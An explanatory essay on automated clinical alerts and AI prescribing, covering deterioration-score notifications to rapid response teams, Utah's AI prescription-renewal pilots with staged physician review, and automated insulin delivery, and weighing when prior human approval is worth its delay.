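A rapid response team is a group of critical care staff who come to a ward when a patient there is getting worse. Usually a nurse or doctor on the ward has to call them. At RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, the records software notifies the team automatically when a patient has a high score on the Epic Deterioration Index. Like the Epic sepsis model, the index is updated every 15 minutes. According to The Hospitalist, it predicts whether a patient will need a rapid response call or intensive care, have a cardiac arrest, or die. Because rapid response calls are one of the outcomes it predicts, the automatic calls will make some of its predictions come true.

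*RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes software that messages the team's mobile devices when a patient's EDI score rises above 60. The score draws on 31 items in the record, including vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments. The software sends no message if the patient is already getting intensive care or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. The comfort care rule keeps the team from being called to a dying patient who has declined emergency treatment, provided somebody has recorded that decision.

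The group first tested the score at its main hospital in 2023, found the alerts oversensitive and adjusted them. It also decided to send the alerts to the response team instead of the bedside nurse or the patient's main doctor, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

The software automates only the request for help, and clinicians still choose the treatment. If it had flagged the dialysis patient at St. Rose, it would have alerted a critical care team who could have seen her catheter before anyone started fluids. The FDA is stricter with time-critical software partly because staff have little time to check its advice, but here the team responds to the alert by checking the patient.

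Thomas Nahass, an intensive care physician at RWJBarnabas, and colleagues published a study of the system in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. The study compared outcomes for 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals before and after the hospitals introduced the system. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* gives the main results.

| High-risk patients | Before | After |
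|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Hospital stays with a rapid response call | 25.3% | 37.5% |

Transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly. Even with the new system, more than 60% of the high-risk stays had no rapid response call. The rules that silence alerts probably explain some of these cases. In others, the team may have looked at the record and decided not to go to the bedside.

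### Why deaths may have fallen

After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower with the system. The unadjusted odds were about 24% lower, so differences between the patients explain roughly a quarter of the drop. An 18% reduction in the odds would lower a death rate of 23.1% to about 19.8%, or 33 fewer deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients. That is a relative reduction in mortality of about 14%, not the 18% that Pennic's article reports.

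Calls rose by 122 per 1,000 stays. If the extra calls alone had prevented those 33 deaths, more than one in four of these calls would have saved a life, which seems too high a rate for visits that rarely led to intensive care. Some patients who would have had a call anyway may have got it sooner, which could also have saved lives, but other changes probably contributed too.

The hospitals had also trained their staff and added alerts to the records system. The researchers credit the combination, and the senior author, Stephen O'Mahony, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". A before-and-after study cannot separate the effects of the score, the training and the alerts from one another, or from the effects of anything else that changed at the hospitals over the same period. RWJBarnabas was still moving its hospitals to Epic's records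 system when it began testing the score, and a new system can change how staff work.

The way patients entered the study could also have lowered the death rate. They counted as high-risk because of their score, which depends on what nurses record. If trained staff measured vital signs more often, the software might have picked up brief abnormalities in patients who were less ill. Adding those patients to the high-risk group would lower its death rate without preventing any deaths. Risk adjustment corrects for this only to the extent that the records show how ill each patient was.

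Pennic writes that the study "proved" the benefit of automatic notifications. Xi (2026) is more careful, reporting an association in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*.

Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) tested the same score with a stronger design in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*. They studied 9,938 patients at one Stanford hospital, where the alert went to the patient's nurse and physician. They compared patients whose scores were just above the alert threshold with those just below it. These patients are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alert. The share of patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert,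 but deaths did not fall.

Researchers at Stanford treated a drop in rapid response calls as a success, while those in New Jersey saw an increase in calls as part of how the system worked. Both views are reasonable because a call can mean that ward staff missed a problem or that somebody acted on one in time. The number of calls is therefore a poor measure of benefit on its own.

The score had no measurable effect in a 30-bed intermediate care unit that displayed it only as a coloured icon. *Implementation of Passive Deterioration Index Alerts in an Intermediate Care Unit* (2025) reports that the charge nurses, who were supposed to examine flagged patients, documented a response to only 18.6% of alerts. Both before and after the icons were introduced, staff had typically started treatment six to eight hours ahead of the alert. An early warning had less to add because patients in such a unit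 get closer attention than those on an ordinary ward.

An unusually accurate score probably doesn't explain much of the RWJBarnabas result. *Epic deterioration index falls short* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the Epic index had one of the lowest AUROCs, 0.808, in a comparison of six early warning scores at seven Yale New Haven hospitals. An earlier study also tested automatic calls. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) covered two ward areas of a British hospital where a monitoring system sent abnormal vital signs straight to the response team. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%). This was also a before-and-after study, with the same weaknesses.

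The best evidence that early warnings can save lives comes from a randomised trial of a different system, which analyses nurses' notes and measurements in real time. NEJM Journal Watch reports that in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients died in units with the system, compared with 0.95% in units without it. Nurses' charting may reflect their worry about a patient before vital signs change, so it could capture some of what other scores miss.

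### Kaiser's remote nurses

At Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, the Advance Alert Monitor calculates each patient's risk from the electronic record. Nurses at a remote centre review the records of high-risk patients before contacting the hospital's rapid response staff, who see the patient and arrange treatment with the doctor.

Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied the introduction of a system that triggers alerts for hospitalized adults at risk of deterioration. It was introduced at 19 hospitals at different times between August 2016 and February 2019, so the researchers could compare patients who triggered an alert with patients who would have triggered one at a hospital still waiting for the system. After adjustment, the patients at hospitals with the system were 16% less likely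 to die within 30 days of the alert.

This design is stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, because a general improvement in care during those years would also have reached many of the hospitals still waiting to start. But Kaiser did not randomise the order of the hospitals, and those that started early may have differed from the rest. The result also covers the whole programme, and no comparison shows how patients would have fared if alerts had gone directly to the hospital teams.

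Elven Mitchell, a Kaiser nurse who serves on a rapid response team, estimated that half of the central team's alerts were false. He told Scientific American that his colleagues have trouble trusting the alerts. If he was describing this system, as seems likely, his estimate applies to alerts that remote nurses had already screened.

A remote nurse can discard an alert when the notes show that a doctor has already dealt with the problem, but must pass on alarming readings that only an examination can explain. Staff may also remember some useful alerts as false. If a nurse finds a patient short of breath and gives oxygen, and the patient recovers, the visit may later seem unnecessary. Mitchell's estimate and the fall in deaths could therefore both be right. But a team that has stopped trusting the alerts may respond more slowly.

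### Utah's prescribing pilots

In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The patient requests a renewal online, and a chatbot asks about symptoms, other drugs and changes in their health. If the AI finds a reason for doubt, it passes the case to a doctor. Otherwise it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible.

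State law would normally forbid this, but in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state agrees not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company for 12 months. Either side can end the agreement at any time, and Doctronic must report complaints and any harm it learns of. The AI may not start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

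Since October 2026, a second pilot has gone further by letting an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, though only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Becker's Hospital Review described the pilot's stages of review that month, and Healthesystems describes the first two stages for Doctronic.

| Stage of review | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla Health (new acne prescriptions) |
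|---|---|---|
| A physician approves every prescription before it takes effect | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A physician reviews every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| A physician checks a sample | About 10% | A weekly sample |

The 10% figure comes from *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore, which describes the first stage differently, as 250 renewals in each class of drug. That would be a much stricter test, because an AI might handle 250 patients on common blood pressure drugs without renewing any prescriptions for blood thinners.

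In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to Utah's medical board, the Utah Department of Commerce adds that Doctronic must show consistent safety before it moves to the next stage, so completing a certain number of cases is not enough.

Reviewing a small number of patients can rule out only common errors. If doctors review 100 patients and find no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. If they find none in 250 patients, the upper limit is about 1.2%, and with 500 it is 0.6%. An error rate of 0.6% might be acceptable for a cream that irritates the skin but not for a drug that can cause a fatal bleed.

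*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which can stop a single wrong output, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many outputs to prevent future harm. The stages move from the first to the second. The middle stage offers a little of both, because a doctor who reviews a renewal the same day might still reach the pharmacy before the patient does. Reviewing random samples finds faults much more slowly. Suppose the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a week and a fault affects two of them. A 10% sample would include a faulty renewal about every five weeks, after roughly ten patients had received one.

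### Results of the first stage

In May 2026, the state published results from Doctronic's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*, the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) quotes a higher figure of 97% from the state's review, where a case counted as agreement if at least one of two physicians agreed. Physicians thought the AI was right to pass a case to a doctor in 69% of the cases it referred, and overcautious in 31%.

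Out of 1,000 requests, then, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals, and a physician would hold back about 65 of them. Without an approval step, those 65 would go to the pharmacy. The AI would also send about 87 patients to a doctor unnecessarily, and they would lose some time. According to slides from the State of Utah, the risks were "generally mild" in the cases of disagreement, and physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. If so, many of the 65 were probably cases on which careful doctors differ.

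These results are less reassuring than they look. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review. The physicians also relied on the information the AI had collected, so they could easily miss a new diagnosis that a patient had forgotten to mention. A physician approved every renewal in the published results, so the results do not show how patients fare without that approval.

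Before the pilot, Doctronic advertised a 99% match between its AI's treatment plans and those of physicians. That figure came from the company's study of 500 urgent care consultations, a different task from the pilot's. In that study, the AI and the clinician agreed on the leading diagnosis only 81% of the time.

### What a pharmacy record leaves out

Doctronic's AI relies on the patient's answers and on pharmacy records of dispensed drugs. Such records may lack information such as kidney tests, blood pressure readings, pregnancy and notes from a recent hospital stay, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Suppose a hospital doctor stops a woman's blood pressure drug because her kidneys are failing. The old prescription can remain active in the pharmacy data, so the AI may renew it unless she mentions the change.

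The office answers that ordinary renewals are often based on no more information than this. Covering doctors approve batches of requests with little review, and pharmacists in most states can give an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so some would otherwise go without their drugs. This is a fair defence of the pilot, but the office acknowledges that a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and that recent information matters most in chronic disease, the only field in which the AI is used.

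The office decided not to require access to the full medical record. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and note the reason if they decline. It argued that the drug list already excluded the drugs for which a full record would matter most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring.

The same memorandum weakens that argument, because it shows that the approved list had not removed the need for laboratory data. It proposes removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list and requiring recent laboratory results for chlorthalidone, a listed diuretic that can disturb the body's salts. For three listed drugs that prevent blood clots, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations before each renewal, and refer the case to a physician if the patient answered yes to any of these.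 These patients would also need regular physician visits and up-to-date laboratory results. The state later reported in slides that it had removed one drug and clarified the process for others.

Doctors have objected more broadly. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension, and members told Medical Economics (2026) that the launch had taken them by surprise. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, but that answers the objection only for the pilot's first stage.

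The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote that agreement between the AI and physicians does not establish that the AI is safe to use alone. It wants independent evidence on missed problems, medication errors and wrongly refused refills before the state removes prior review. It also argues that a refill request can be a chance to discover that a patient is getting worse. A doctor who quickly approves the refill without speaking to the patient would miss that chance too, so this argument supports contact with patients more than it supports requiring a doctor's approval.

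Delay can also do harm. A patient who runs out of a blood thinner while waiting for an appointment could have a stroke. The office cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Faster renewals would help only some of these patients, since many stop because of side effects or cost, or forget doses.

It is also less clear who is responsible for a mistake when no doctor has approved the decision. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped most claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. These changes would give the company more reason to find its AI's errors once doctors no longer check each case.

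### Automated insulin delivery

Automated insulin delivery has gone furthest in replacing approval with other safeguards. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm adjusts the flow of insulin from a pump. If the algorithm made an adjustment every five minutes, the user would have to approve 288 a day, including while asleep. Instead, the pump limits how much insulin the algorithm can give, an alarm sounds if glucose is too low or the sensor fails, and the user can switch off the automation or stop the pump. Most systems still rely on the user to enter meals, because the sensor detects them only after glucose has begun to rise. A sensor that reads too high can still lead to an overdose within the permitted limit. Absorbed insulin cannot be removed, though eating sugar usually counteracts it.

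### Where prior approval is worth the delay

| | Automatic call to a response team | AI prescription | Automated insulin dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people undo a wrong action? | Yes, the team can leave | They can stop the drug, but not always reverse the harm | Usually, with sugar, if someone notices in time |
| How fast can a wrong action cause harm? | Rarely harms the patient directly | Hours to months | Often within an hour or two |
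| What does waiting for approval cost? | Possibly the patient's life | Often little, but a lot if the drug runs out | Poor glucose control, especially overnight |
| What information may the software lack? | How the patient looks, unrecorded wishes | Recent tests, new diagnoses, pregnancy | Unannounced meals, exercise, a blocked tube |

An approval step adds least to the automatic call, because the team examines the patient when it arrives. A wrong call mainly wastes the team's time, although another patient may need the team at that moment. A hospital with many false alarms might still want remote nurses to screen the alarms, as Kaiser does, if the nurses can do it within minutes.

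Insulin pumps can work without prior approval partly because a sensor measures the effect of each dose. If the algorithm gives slightly too much insulin, the sensor shows glucose falling, and the algorithm can reduce the next dose before the user is in danger. Reversibility alone does not explain why pumps can work this way, because a wrong dose can act as fast as a correct one.

A prescription has no such feedback. If the AI renews a drug that is slowly damaging a patient's kidneys, it may receive no further information until the next request, up to 90 days later, and then only if someone has done a blood test and the result reaches it. Acne treatments are a safer starting point because patients can see irritated skin and stop using the cream. But a new prescription also depends on the right diagnosis, and some acne creams are unsuitable in pregnancy.

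Prior approval is most valuable for renewals of drugs whose harm patients cannot notice early, particularly when the patient has enough tablets left to wait a day. But a physician who sees only the AI's summary and the pharmacy record cannot supply a missing blood test result. For chlorthalidone, Utah's proposal to withhold the renewal until a recent result is on file would probably protect patients better than a physician's approval.
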